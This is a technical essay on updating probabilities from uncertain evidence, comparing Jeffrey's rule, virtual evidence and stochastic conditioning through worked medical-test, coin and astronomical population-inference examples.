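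The converse holds under the mild condition that, for any two values of either partition, some value of the other is compatible with both. Equal final probabilities then require equal Bayes factors, which is why the two columns differ for the altered suspects.

| Bayes factor | Handedness, then sex | Sex, then handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Left-handed against right-handed | 4.00 | 2.45 |
| Woman against man | 1.10 | 2.33 |

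A detective who hears about handedness first needs evidence of 4:1 to raise the probability that the culprit is left-handed from 50% to 80%. After the report on sex, that probability is already 62%, and evidence of 2.45:1 is enough to raise it to 80%. The two columns therefore describe different evidence, and we should not expect them to lead to the same opinion.

Wagner's condition excludes two reports on the same partition, and in that case equal Bayes factors aren't necessary for the order not to matter. Suppose that one photograph of a cloth favours green by 4:1, and that a blurred copy of it, seen alone, favours green by 2:1. Someone who sees the original first gets 4:1 from it and nothing more from the copy. Someone who sees the copy first gets 2:1 from it and another 2:1 from the original. The total is 4:1 in both orders, although each photograph's Bayes factor depends on which is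 seen first.

Jeffrey tried to simplify Field's scheme by using the ratio of new to old probability instead of the ratio of odds. Wagner shows that this can fail, because such a ratio limits what the old probability can be. A ratio of 2, for example, is possible only if the old probability is at most one half. In the altered example, the report on sex multiplies the women's probabilities by 1.029 and the men's by 0.9375 when it comes second. Applying the same factors to the original prior gives four numbers that add up to 0.983 instead of 1. In Jeffrey's worked example, the total is 1.009. Jeffrey noticed the error and saw that rescaling would fix it, but he never discussed it in print. After rescaling, only the proportions between the factors matter, and these are the Bayes factors.

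### Reading two columnists

The same question arises when someone updates on another person's forecast. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) imagine a reader who is 40% confident that Candidate X will win an election, and then reads a columnist who puts the chance at 80%. The reader considers the columnist equally informed and competent. In their account, the reader first combines 0.4 and 0.8 into a new probability that X will win, and then uses Jeffrey's rule to adjust their other probabilities, such as the probability that X's party will win a majority.

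Pettigrew and Weisberg recommend that the reader condition on the fact that the columnist said 80%, where possible. They offer the two steps for readers who lack the necessary probabilities or find the full calculation too demanding.

The obvious way to combine the numbers is to average them, which gives 0.6. The alternative is to multiply them and rescale, a rule known as upco or multiplicative pooling:

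(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73

Suppose the reader then sees another column, which gives a candidate for a different seat a 60% chance of winning. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, the reader's prior probabilities for the four combined results are in the proportions 3:1:2:4. For the first column, upco multiplies each result's proportion by 8 if X wins and by 2 otherwise. For the second, it multiplies each proportion by 6 if the other candidate wins and by 4 otherwise.

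| | Both win | Only X wins | Only the other wins | Neither wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| After the column on X | 24 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| After both, X first | 144 | 32 | 24 | 32 |
| After the column on the other seat | 18 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| After both, the other seat first | 144 | 32 | 24 | 32 |

Dividing the final proportions by 8 gives 18:4:3:4, so the probability that both win is 18/29, or 0.62. Averaging gives different answers in the two orders. The other candidate's chance of winning ends at 0.592 if the reader starts with the column on X, and at 0.627 if the reader starts with the other column. Pettigrew and Weisberg note that averaging can happen to give the same answer in both orders, for instance when both columnists already agree with the reader.

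Upco is Field's formula in another notation. A columnist who says 80% has the same effect as an experience with β = 4, so Field's work already contained the proof that upco commutes. Pettigrew and Weisberg themselves prove that no other rule meeting four conditions always commutes in this way.

| Condition | What it requires | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If the columnist says 50%, a higher prior gives a higher result | Pettigrew and Weisberg give no exception |
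| Uniformity preservation | 50% combined with 50% gives 50% | Shared ignorance may point to a conspiracy to keep everyone in the dark |
| Continuity | The result doesn't jump as a probability approaches a limit | A probability might gain extra weight on crossing the threshold for belief |
| Symmetry | Swapping the two opinions makes no difference | One person is better informed or more competent |

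They call symmetry perhaps the most restrictive condition, since exceptions are common. They also assume that the result depends only on the two probabilities and not, for example, on the topic, although a columnist may know one constituency well and another badly. They grant that order should sometimes matter. If a pundit gives a serious opinion when consulted first, but takes such offence at being consulted second that he adopts wild views, the interviewer has to take the order into account.

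The proof builds on Wagner's theorem. If the reader and the columnist are both at 50%, uniformity preservation makes the Bayes factor 1. Suppose the reader first reads about a closely linked proposition, which moves the original probability away from 50%. For the updates to commute, the columnist's 50% must still have a Bayes factor of 1, so it never changes the reader's opinion, whatever that opinion is. By symmetry, a reader who starts at 50% adopts the columnist's opinion exactly, so an 80% forecast has a Bayes factor of 4. By Wagner's theorem, the factor must also be 4 from every other starting point, and the rule with this property is upco. Some rules that fail symmetry also commute, such as never changing one's mind.

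It is hard to accept that 50% is neutral for an informed columnist. If the reader and the columnist have studied the same polls and both say 80%, upco counts the polls twice and gives 94%. Upco suits a columnist whose opinion started from 50% and who has evidence that the reader lacks, but a columnist can be as competent as the reader without meeting either condition.

The neutral point also depends on how one divides up the question. Suppose that three candidates are standing, and the reader and the columnist both give each of them a probability of one third. If they combine their opinions on all three, X stays at one third. If they combine only their opinions on whether X will win, X's probability falls to

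(1/3 × 1/3) / (1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3) = 1/5

The theorem doesn't remove this choice, because its conditions apply to each partition separately.

Order can also matter when a group receives new evidence together. Its members can update separately and then pool their opinions, or pool first and then update the pooled opinion. A pooling method is externally Bayesian if both orders give the same distribution. Wagner (2010) proved that, for discrete distributions, these methods are exactly those that commute with Jeffrey updates specified by ratios of new to old odds.

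The order in which Upco combines separate sources doesn't matter, but when members share evidence, the result depends on whether they update before or after pooling. Suppose two members assign probabilities of 40% and 80%, and both see the same evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4:1. If they pool first, the evidence multiplies the pooled odds by 4, giving a probability of 0.914. If they update first, each opinion already includes the evidence, so multiplying their odds counts it twice and gives 0.977. Pooling by the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.867 in either order.

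### Reversing the numbers and reversing the experiences

The suspects also illustrate a defence of Jeffrey's rule that leaves its inputs as they are. Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, argued that the rule isn't defective, because reversing the reported probabilities doesn't reverse the experiences behind them. The detective needs a more telling experience to reach 80% on handedness from 50% than from 62%. If the same two experiences had come in the opposite order, they would have produced different intermediate probabilities. On this view, the rule needs to give the same result whichever order the experiences come in, and the usual examples never test that.

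Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, replies that if Lange's defence is right, the inputs to Jeffrey's rule differ from those of ordinary conditioning in a way that makes them defective. Cassell concludes that the rule is at fault either because its inputs don't commute or because they are the wrong kind of input.

The reply is strong if an input is supposed to represent what someone learned. When a detective conditions on "the culprit is left-handed", the information is the same whether it arrives first or last. But a new probability of 0.8 doesn't show how strong the evidence was unless the earlier probability is also known. Jeffrey's rule can still correctly give the consequences of the new opinion, since it was never meant to explain how the detective arrived at 0.8.

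## Learning one parameter from many uncertain observations

A reasoner often has many uncertain reports about the same hidden quantity, which can magnify small differences between the update rules. Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability x, which has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Someone tosses it n times, and for each toss we receive only a note that reads "heads, 0.8".

After one note, every rule gives x a mean of 0.6. A clear head would raise the mean from 1/2 to 2/3 and a clear tail would lower it to 1/3, so Jeffrey's rule gives 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. Virtual evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4:1 gives the same distribution, because heads and tails were equally probable beforehand. Stochastic conditioning gives Beta(1.8, 1.2), which has the same mean but is slightly narrower.

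### Ten identical notes

Applying Jeffrey's rule to several notes at once requires a joint distribution over the outcomes of all the tosses. The simplest choice is to treat the tosses as independent, each with a 0.8 probability of heads. The rule then averages the ordinary posteriors over every possible sequence, weighting each by the sequence's probability. A sequence with k heads gives x the distribution Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), whose mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The expected number of heads is 0.8n, so the average of these means is (0.8n + 1)/(n + 2), or 0.75 for ten notes.

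For stochastic conditioning, Tolpin and colleagues use fractional counts of heads and tails. After ten notes, these counts give Beta(9, 3), which also has a mean of 0.75.

For each note, virtual evidence multiplies the prior by 0.8x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.2 + 0.6x. After ten notes the posterior is proportional to (0.2 + 0.6x)¹⁰, with mean 0.889. The table gives the mean of x, with its standard deviation in brackets.

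| Notes | Averaging over independent reports | Stochastic conditioning | Virtual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 (0.271) | 0.600 (0.245) | 0.600 (0.271) |
| 2 | 0.650 (0.248) | 0.650 (0.213) | 0.679 (0.242) |
| 10 | 0.750 (0.157) | 0.750 (0.120) | 0.889 (0.102) |
| 100 | 0.794 (0.056) | 0.794 (0.040) | 0.987 (0.013) |

As n grows, the first two methods converge to 0.8 and virtual evidence converges to 1. Each answer is correct under one interpretation of the notes.

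Averaging suits someone who has considered all ten tosses together and is still 80% sure that each landed heads, with independent errors. This person expects about eight heads, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. With thousands of tosses, the share of heads would almost certainly be close to 80%, so x must be close to 0.8.

Stochastic conditioning gives the posterior for exactly eight heads and two tails, which is right if the notes record a known total but not which tosses were heads. This posterior is narrower than the one from averaging because the total is certain. For large n, averaging gives a standard deviation about √2 times as large, since uncertainty about the number of heads adds as much variance as the randomness of the tosses.

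Virtual evidence suits a scanner that examines each toss separately and signals the correct side 80% of the time. A coin with x = 0.8 would then produce a "heads" signal on only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of tosses, and the rest of the notes would read "tails, 0.8". The probability of ten "heads" signals in a row is 0.02 for that coin and 0.11 for a coin that always lands heads, so ten such notes are evidence for the second coin, even though each note alone is weak. Given all ten, each toss is 97% likely to have been a head, because the other nine notes are evidence about the coin.

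### Two notes in detail

Before any notes arrive, two tosses are more likely to match than to differ, because both depend on x. The probability is 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails, and 1/6 for each mixed order.

One way to use two notes is to apply Jeffrey's rule twice. The first note multiplies the probability of both sequences that start with heads by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the probability of both that start with tails by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. This also raises the probability of heads on the second toss from 0.5 to 0.6. The second note therefore multiplies the probability of both sequences that end with heads by 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33, and the probability of both that end with tails by 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

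| | Before | Two Jeffrey updates | Averaging over independent reports | Virtual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.333 | 0.711 | 0.640 | 0.762 |
| Heads, tails | 0.167 | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.095 |
| Tails, heads | 0.167 | 0.089 | 0.160 | 0.095 |
| Tails, tails | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| First toss is heads | 0.5 | 0.844 | 0.8 | 0.857 |
| Second toss is heads | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.857 |
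| Mean of x | 0.5 | 0.661 | 0.650 | 0.679 |

In every column, the mean of x is the expected number of heads plus 1, divided by 4. The methods give different means for x only because they give different expected numbers of heads.

The two Jeffrey updates leave the first toss with a 0.844 probability of heads because the second note is also evidence about the coin. This is correct if the second note's 0.8 already takes the first note into account. The writer of the second note expected heads with probability 0.6 beforehand, so the new evidence favored heads by 2.67:1 instead of 4:1. If both tosses should end up at 0.8, iterative proportional fitting brings the first back to 0.8 and the mean of x back to 0.65.

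Each further note of this kind has less effect. After ten Jeffrey updates, x has a mean of 0.784 and a standard deviation of 0.188. Once we expect heads with probability 0.8, another note that reads "0.8" changes nothing. The mean therefore approaches 0.8, but the standard deviation levels off at about 0.18 however many notes arrive.

Averaging over independent reports has a different problem, which is that it treats the tosses as independent. The prior links them through x, and separate uncertain observations of the two tosses can't remove that link. If the first toss in the table later turns out to be tails, we should become less confident that the second was heads, because both tosses came from one coin. Under virtual evidence, the probability that the second toss was heads falls from 0.857 to 0.667, but under averaging it stays at 0.8.

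To prove this, we divide the new probabilities in the averaging column by the old ones, which shows that the evidence must have favoured the four sequences in the ratio 16:8:8:1. If one glimpse favours heads on the first toss by a to 1, and another favours heads on the second by b to 1, together they favour the four sequences in the ratio ab:a:b:1. Matching the last three numbers requires a and b to both be 8, but then the first number would be 64, not 16. The consistency theorem of Munk and colleagues includes a general version of this result, in which independent reports require a separate hidden quantity for each observable. Exact reports are an exception because they leave no uncertainty about the tosses.

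A different kind of evidence, such as an uncertain count of the heads, could produce the ratio 16:8:8:1. Totals of two, one and zero heads each have a prior probability of 1/3, so a count whose likelihoods under those totals were in the ratio 16:8:1 would give exactly the probabilities in the averaging column. The method is therefore coherent for someone who judges the tosses as a whole, but not for someone who combines separate observations of each toss.

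### One prior counted ten times

In practice, the notes are often someone else's posterior probabilities, which already include that person's prior. Suppose ten people each expect the coin to land heads with probability 0.7. Each is responsible for one toss but fails to see it, and so writes "heads, 0.7". The notes contain no evidence, so the mean of x should stay at 0.5. Treating them as virtual evidence at 7:3 raises the mean to 0.854, and averaging over independent reports raises it to 0.667. Both calculations are wrong because they treat ten copies of one prior as ten observations.

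The repair is to divide each report by the interim prior p₀(y) that its author started from. As in the earlier conversion of Jeffrey's rule into virtual evidence, q(y)/p₀(y) is proportional to p(d|y), the likelihood of the data d that the author saw. If d depends on x only through y, the likelihood of x from this report is

∫ p(y|x) p(d|y) dy ∝ ∫ p(y|x) q(y) / p₀(y) dy

To combine several reports, multiply these integrals. This requires the authors' errors to be independent, but the reports can have different interim priors.

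For a coin note written by someone who started from even odds, the integral becomes a sum of two terms:

x × 0.8/0.5 + (1 − x) × 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 + 1.2x

This is twice the virtual-evidence likelihood of 0.2 + 0.6x, and the factor of 2 cancels. Dividing out the interim prior therefore recovers virtual evidence, with a mean of 0.889 after ten notes. The same ten notes would give different answers if their authors had started from different priors.

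| Author's prior probability of heads | Strength of a note that reads "heads, 0.8" | Mean of x after ten notes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4:1 for heads | 0.889 |
| 0.7 | 1.7:1 for heads | 0.802 |
| 0.8 | 1:1 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 2.25:1 for tails | 0.150 |

In the last row, each author saw something that made heads less probable than before, so the ten notes are strong evidence that the coin usually lands tails, even though they all favour heads. A reader who does not know the interim prior cannot tell whether the notes are evidence for heads or for tails.

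### From a catalogue to a population

Astronomers face a larger version of the coin problem when they try to learn how some property is distributed across a population of planets, galaxies or black holes. Each object is like one toss that they have seen imperfectly. Here x is the population's parameters, y is one object's true property, and q is the posterior distribution that another team has published for that object.

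In *Inferring the eccentricity distribution* (2010), Hogg, Myers and Bovy worked out the method for the orbits of planets and binary stars. Eccentricity measures how elongated an orbit is, with 0 for a circle. The best-fitting eccentricity tends to be higher than the true one, so the eccentricities in a histogram of best fits are too high on average, and adding more stars doesn't correct the error.

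Teams usually publish a posterior as a list of K random draws, y₁ to y_K. The integral for each object then becomes an average over its draws:

(1/K) Σ p(y_k|x) / p₀(y_k)

Each draw gets more weight if the proposed population makes it more probable than the interim prior did. Hogg and colleagues tested this on simulated stars with 30 velocity measurements each. With 300 stars, the method recovered the true distribution far better than the histogram did. They used 100,000 draws per star, but the results were only slightly worse with 50.

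They also warn against the shortcut of adding up the posteriors themselves, which gives each object a little weight in every bin where it might belong. They call this "always incorrect" because it adds the measurement errors a second time. Astronomers who study galaxies call the shortcut stacking. Stacking matches averaging over independent reports in the coin example, where the estimate settles on 0.8 because that is the average of the notes.

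*How not to obtain the redshift distribution from probabilistic redshift estimates* (Malz, 2021) gives a simple case. Redshift is the stretching of a galaxy's light, which astronomers use to estimate its distance. Suppose that every galaxy has the same redshift and that each estimate has a normal error with variance σ². The estimates then have a variance of σ², and each posterior adds its own variance of σ², so the stack has a variance of 2σ² although the true variance is zero. Even a histogram of the estimates is closer, with a variance of σ². In the corrected method, the expected variance of the estimates is the population's variance plus σ². Since the observed variance is σ², the inferred population variance is close to zero.

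According to Malz, stacking works only if the data are perfect or the interim prior already equals the true distribution. He proves the second case for data that carry no information, but it holds on average for data of any quality, because posteriors average to the prior when the prior is correct. Astronomers who already knew the true distribution, however, would not need a survey to estimate it. Calling stacking "always incorrect" is therefore slightly too strong, though the exceptions are of little practical use.

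The correction fails if it uses the wrong interim prior. Malz and Hogg (2020), in *How to obtain the redshift distribution from probabilistic redshift estimates*, simulated a catalogue whose interim prior was not flat, then analysed it as if it were. They describe the resulting bias as disastrous. Most programs that estimate redshifts don't publish their prior, so Malz and Hogg urge the programs' developers to supply it.

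Dividing by the interim prior also can't restore values that the prior excluded. Foreman-Mackey, Hogg and Morton (2014) point out in *Exoplanet population inference and the abundance of Earth analogs* that the proposed population may only cover values that the interim prior allowed. Where that prior was very small but not zero, a few draws get very large weights and the average becomes unreliable. A broad interim prior is therefore the most useful choice for a catalogue, even if nobody believes it describes the population.

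Blunt, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for a Peak at ~0.3 in the Eccentricity Distribution*, applied the method to giant planets from a survey of 719 stars, with 50 draws per planet. They first resampled the draws from the survey's orbit fits to match a uniform prior on eccentricity. For planets of about 3 to 20 Jupiter masses, orbits with eccentricities between 0.2 and 0.4 were more common than nearly circular ones in 99% of their posterior samples.

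The largest current application is to gravitational waves, the ripples in space that detectors pick up when black holes merge. In *GWTC-5.0*, the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations (2026) reweighted stored posterior draws to study a population of 267 mergers. They inferred that 69% to 84% of black holes in merging pairs spin at no more than half the maximum rate.

De Santi, Gerosa and Mould (2026), in *Gravitational-wave hierarchical inference from population samples*, show that analysts must account for the interim prior even when it is flat. The published prior is uniform in the two black holes' masses as they appear at the detector, where redshift makes them look larger. That prior contains a factor m₁(1 + z)² when written in terms of the larger black hole's true mass m₁, the ratio of the two masses and the redshift z. An analyst who left this factor out would mistake the extra weight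 the prior gives to heavy, distant black holes for a feature of the population.

Simulations of how stars evolve can produce examples of merging black holes but usually give no formula for their distribution, so p(y|x) is hard to compute. For this case, De Santi and colleagues estimate the same integral by drawing y from the simulation instead and averaging q(y)/p₀(y) over those draws.

Both versions also need a correction for undetected mergers, since heavy and nearby ones are easier to detect. The collaborations estimate what fraction of each proposed population the detectors would have found, and include it in the likelihood. In the coin example, suppose the scanner files a note only when its signal favours heads, and nobody knows how many tosses went unreported. Every note then reads "heads, 0.8" whatever the coin's bias. The likelihood of each note, 0.2 + 0.6x, has to be divided by the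 probability that the scanner files a note at all, which is also 0.2 + 0.6x. Ten notes therefore leave the mean of x at 0.5, whereas without the correction it would be 0.889.

Once astronomers have estimated the population, they can use that estimate as a better prior for each object, just as the ten coin notes raised the probability of heads on each toss from 0.8 to 0.97. *Gravitational-wave astronomy requires population-informed parameter estimation* (2026) applies this to an earlier catalogue of mergers. The estimated mass of the catalogue's heaviest black hole falls only from 131 to 127 solar masses, but the upper error shrinks from 23 to 14.

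### One patient or three

All these calculations assume that the reports share one x. If a question leaves this out, even perfectly clear observations can lead to different answers. Jacobs sent such a question to about a hundred colleagues in AI and medical statistics. Using the disease and test of model A, he asked for the new probability of disease after two positive results and one negative. He told them to state their interpretation if anything was unclear, such as whether all three tests were on the same person.

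What he calls Jeffrey's route is Jeffrey's rule with q(positive) = 2/3:

2/3 × 0.1059 + 1/3 × 0.0087 = 0.0735

In Pearl's route, one conditions on all three results together:

0.05 × 0.9² × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.4² × 0.6) = 0.0425

The first probability is higher than the prevalence of 0.05 and the second is lower. Jacobs argues informally that a rise makes more sense, because two positives out of three is more than the 42.5% the model predicts.

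His argument is sound for three patients who each took one test. Their average probability of disease is 0.0735, so we should expect 0.22 of them to be ill. But for one patient who took all three tests, the probability of disease should fall. A positive result is 2.25 times as probable for someone with the disease as for someone without it, while a negative result is 6 times as probable for someone without it. Two positives and a negative therefore have a combined likelihood ratio of 2.25²/6 = 0.84, which is slight evidence against disease.

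Seventeen people replied. Those in AI mostly treated the tests as three results from one patient throughout. Most of the medical statisticians treated them as coming from separate patients in calculating the probability of two positives and a negative, which gives 0.312, compared with 0.286 for a single patient. Nobody used Jeffrey's method for the update, and three people who had assumed separate patients then switched to Pearl's, in effect answering the first part of the question for three patients and the second part for one. The survey was small and informal, and its wording deliberately left the number of patients open, so the replies are better evidence that the question is ambiguous than that the specialists made mistakes.

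Jeffrey's method in this sense corresponds to ten notes about ten different coins, each tossed once, whereas averaging treats the notes as independent reports about one coin. Each of the ten coins then has a posterior mean of 0.6, and notes about other coins don't change it.

The gap between Pearl's route and Jeffrey's widens with more data. Jacobs and Stein ask the same question about a better test, with a specificity of 95%. After two positives and one negative, the probability of disease is 64% by Pearl's route and 33% by Jeffrey's. After 2,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, Pearl's route makes it practically certain that a single patient is ill. Jeffrey's route still gives 33%, meaning that about 980 of 3,000 patients probably have the disease.

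## What the predictive distributions look like

After updating on "positive, 0.8", a doctor might want to predict what the blurred strip will show under a better lamp, or how a new test on the same patient will turn out. These two predictions are very different. In model B, the corresponding predictions are of the reading behind "2, plus or minus 1" and of a further exact reading of the same x.

| Rule | Blurred strip is positive | New strip is positive | Original reading: mean, variance | New reading: mean, variance |
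|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 0.425 | 0.425 | 1, 1.09 | 1, 1.09 |
| Jeffrey's rule | 0.8 | 0.443 | 2, 1 | 1.917, 1.014 |
| Virtual evidence | 0.747 | 0.441 | 1.522, 0.522 | 1.478, 0.612 |
| Stochastic conditioning | – | 0.433 | – | 1.917, 0.173 |

For the imperfectly observed quantity y, Jeffrey's rule returns the report q, because it takes q as the new distribution of y. Virtual evidence returns λ(y)p(y), normalized, which is a compromise between the report and the prior predictive distribution. In model B, the compromise lies slightly more than halfway from 1 to 2 (1.09/2.09 of the way).

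Stochastic conditioning has no entry in these columns because its report describes a whole collection of strips or readings. An item picked at random from the laboratory's record has the distribution q. But the rule links the report only to x, so the model's forecast for any single observation is the same as its forecast for a new strip or reading.

The doctor is 80% sure that the blurred strip is positive but gives a new strip only a 44% chance of being positive, because the patient is probably healthy and healthy people test positive 40% of the time. If the doctor could read the first strip with certainty, the forecast for the second would be 45.3% after a positive and 40.4% after a negative.

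### Where the width comes from

To predict a new observation y′ under Jeffrey's rule, average p(y′|x) over the updated distribution of x. If y and y′ are independent given x, this gives

p(y′|report) = ∫ p(y′|x) [∫ p(x|y) q(y) dy] dx = ∫ p(y′|y) q(y) dy

The forecast is therefore a mixture of the ordinary posterior predictive distributions, one for each value that y might have had, with the reported probabilities as weights. Its variance has two parts:

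Var(y′) = E[Var(y′|y)] + Var(E[y′|y])

where the outer mean and variance are taken over q. The first part is the variance that would remain if we knew y exactly. The second is the spread of the forecasts that different values of y would lead to. In model B these are 0.173 and 0.842, which add up to 1.014, so over four fifths of the variance comes from not knowing the original reading.

The same formula applies to virtual evidence if we replace q with the compromise distribution, whose variance is 0.522. The second part shrinks to 0.842 × 0.522 = 0.439, and the total is 0.612. Stochastic conditioning has only the first part, because its calculation doesn't depend on the width of the report.

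These differences matter to a laboratory that wants to know whether its next reading is surprising. The central 95% of the forecast runs from −0.06 to 3.89 under Jeffrey's rule, from −0.05 to 3.01 under virtual evidence, and from 1.10 to 2.73 under stochastic conditioning. A reading of 0.9 would look like an instrument fault only under stochastic conditioning, because it falls within the other two ranges.

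### Forecasts with two peaks

Forecasts with the same mean and variance can have different shapes. Suppose a digit on the display is smudged, and the reasoner is 50% sure that the reading was 1 and 50% sure that it was 3. This report has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, like N(2, 1), so under Jeffrey's rule the forecast for a new reading again has a mean of 1.917 and a variance of 1.014. But this forecast has two peaks, near 1 and 2.83, and its density at the mean is about 17% of its density at either peak.

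Two equally weighted normal distributions with the same variance produce two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. In model B, an exact reading leaves a predictive standard deviation of 0.415, and the predictive mean moves by 1/1.09 for each unit of y, so two candidate readings must differ by more than 0.91 to produce two peaks. If each candidate also has an uncertainty of 0.3, they must differ by more than about 1.1. Closer candidates produce a single broad peak.

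If the smudge looks equally like a 1 and a 3, and the reasoner treats it as virtual evidence, the prior still favours 1, with weights of 86% for 1 and 14% for 3. The forecast keeps a small second peak near 2.83. Stochastic conditioning uses only the report's mean, so it puts a single narrow peak at 1.917, close to where Jeffrey's forecast has its dip. This method suits a record of many readings, but not a single smudged digit.

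The coin notes also lead to a mixture. If we knew that k of n tosses were heads, the number of heads in m further tosses would have a Beta-binomial distribution, meaning a binomial distribution averaged over the Beta posterior for x. The chance of j heads is

C(m, j) B(1 + k + j, 1 + n − k + m − j) / B(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

where C(m, j) counts the possible orders and B is the Beta function. With ten notes that read "heads, 0.8", we don't know k, so the forecast is a mixture of eleven of these distributions.

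Virtual evidence and averaging over independent reports both mix the same eleven distributions, but with different weights. Averaging uses the binomial probabilities of k heads in ten tosses, which give k = 10 a weight of 0.11. Virtual evidence also multiplies by the prior predictive probability of each sequence, which makes the weights proportional to 4^k and gives k = 10 a weight of 0.75. Stochastic conditioning uses the single distribution for k = 8.

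| Forecast for ten further tosses | Expected heads | Standard deviation | Probability of ten heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over independent reports | 7.5 | 2.02 | 0.18 |
| Stochastic conditioning | 7.5 | 1.78 | 0.12 |
| Virtual evidence | 8.9 | 1.39 | 0.45 |

### Do the predictions move towards the report?

If a model predicted 42.5% positive strips and then received a report of 80%, its forecast was in some sense wrong, and we might hope that updating reduces the error. We can measure the error by D(q‖p), the KL divergence of the report q from the forecast p for a new observation.

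| Divergence of the report from the forecast (nats) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 0.295 | 0.461 |
| Jeffrey's rule | 0.268 | 0.003 |
| Virtual evidence | 0.271 | 0.294 |
| Stochastic conditioning | 0.283 | 1.539 |

In *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong*, Jacobs (2021) proved that Jeffrey's rule never increases this divergence if y has finitely many values and the prior gives each a positive probability. His example is a teacher whose mood affects the marks they expect from their pupils. The teacher starts out 50% likely to be optimistic, but every pupil scores 5 or less out of 10. Jeffrey's rule lowers the probability of optimism to 25%, and the divergence falls from 1.336 to 1.087.

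Jacobs's proof relies on results about the eigenvalues of non-negative matrices, including one that he calls a "mathematical bazooka", and he asked whether an easier proof existed. Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025) gave one in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*, using the theory of expectation–maximisation, a standard method for estimating a distribution from incomplete data. Each round of that method uses the current estimate to calculate probabilities for the missing values, then re-estimates the distribution from those probabilities. A Jeffrey update is one such round, with x as the missing value.

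In the notation used here, let p′(x) be the distribution after the update. Write p*(y) for the new forecast and p*(x|y) for the posterior that a clear result y would give if we started from p′(x). Bayes's rule holds before and after the update with the same likelihood p(y|x), so dividing one version by the other gives

p*(y) / p(y) = [p′(x) / p(x)] × [p(x|y) / p*(x|y)]

Take logarithms and average over q(y) p(x|y). The left side becomes the fall in the divergence. On the right, averaging p(x|y) over q gives p′(x), so

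fall in divergence = D(p′‖p) + Σ q(y) D(p(x|y)‖p*(x|y))

Neither term can be negative, which proves the theorem. In model A the fall is 0.0271 nats, of which 0.0116 comes from the change in the probability of disease and the rest from the second term. The theorem applies only to this measure. Jacobs gives an example in which both Jeffrey's and Pearl's rules increase the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

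Virtual evidence has no such guarantee. In another of Jacobs's examples, x has two equally likely values and y has three, with reported weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Treating these weights as likelihoods raises the divergence from 0.238 to 0.240, whereas Jeffrey's rule lowers it to 0.221. But likelihoods aren't a forecast the model should match. Jacobs proves that Pearl's rule never lowers the probability that a new observation would produce the same evidence. In model A, the probability that a new strip would give the scanner's signal rises from 0.455 to 0.464.

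Stochastic conditioning causes a large increase in model B because its forecast is narrow, with a variance of 0.173 compared with 1 for the report. Stochastic conditioning can also fail in model A. Jacobs considers a report of one positive and one negative result. The variational free energy update, which has the same formula as stochastic conditioning, lowers the probability of disease from 0.05 to 0.031. The forecast probability of a positive result then drops from 0.425 to 0.416, further from the reported 0.5, and the divergence rises from 0.0114 to 0.0144 nats.

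Jacobs reports that the update fails in this way for 37 of the 100 reports with one to ten positives and one to ten negatives. The formula gives 45, which are all the reports with between 42.5% and 68.8% positives. His figure is correct for the 81 reports with one to nine positives and one to nine negatives.

He finds this puzzling because the theory behind the update describes the brain as correcting its prediction errors, and he suggests that the theory should use Jeffrey's rule instead. For repeated tests on one patient, though, the forecast should move away from the report. A record of 50% is evidence that the patient is healthy, so the best forecast for the next strip moves towards 40%. It makes sense to aim for a forecast close to the report only when the model can produce one by mixing values of x, as it can for a population.

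### Applying the same report repeatedly

Using Jeffrey's rule twice on the same blurred strip changes nothing the second time, because the strip already has the probability in the report. We get a different procedure if we keep only the new probability of disease, recalculate the forecast for a new strip from the test's original error rates, and apply the old report to that forecast. Repeating this in model A gives:

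| Applications | Probability of disease | Forecast of a positive strip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.425 |
| 1 | 0.086 | 0.443 |
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.472 |
| 5 | 0.431 | 0.615 |
| 10 | 0.727 | 0.764 |
| 20 | 0.796 | 0.798 |

The probability of disease approaches 0.8, which equals the reported share of positives only by coincidence. If a share d of the population is ill, the share of positive strips is 0.9d + 0.4(1 − d), and this equals 0.8 when d = 0.8. If the report were 60% positives, the probability of disease would approach 0.4.

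In *Tomographic Limits of the Petz Recovery Map*, Sidajaya, Aw and colleagues (2026) prove that this procedure converges to the maximum-likelihood distribution of x, the one that makes the reported frequencies most probable, if the starting distribution gives every value of x some probability. If no two distributions of x produce the same forecast and one distribution reproduces the report exactly, the procedure converges to that distribution. In model B, repeated use of the report N(2, 1) leads to N(2, 0.91) for x, because adding the instrument's error variance of 0.09 reproduces the report.

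The limit of repeated application is the right answer to a question about a population. On the earlier ward, where 80 of 100 patients tested positive, applying Jeffrey's rule once gives an expected 8.6 ill patients, because the calculation keeps the assumption that the ward was drawn from a population with a 5% prevalence. But such a ward should produce about 42 positives, give or take 5, so 80 is strong evidence that the assumption is wrong. Applying the rule repeatedly removes the assumption and gives an estimate of the ward's prevalence based on the test results alone, which is 80%.

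The procedure is therefore no longer updating. It uses one report many times as if each use were new evidence, and the prior does not affect the limit above. A doctor who started with a prevalence of 50% would also finish at 80%. Someone with real information about the prevalence should instead give it a prior distribution and condition once on the 80 positives.

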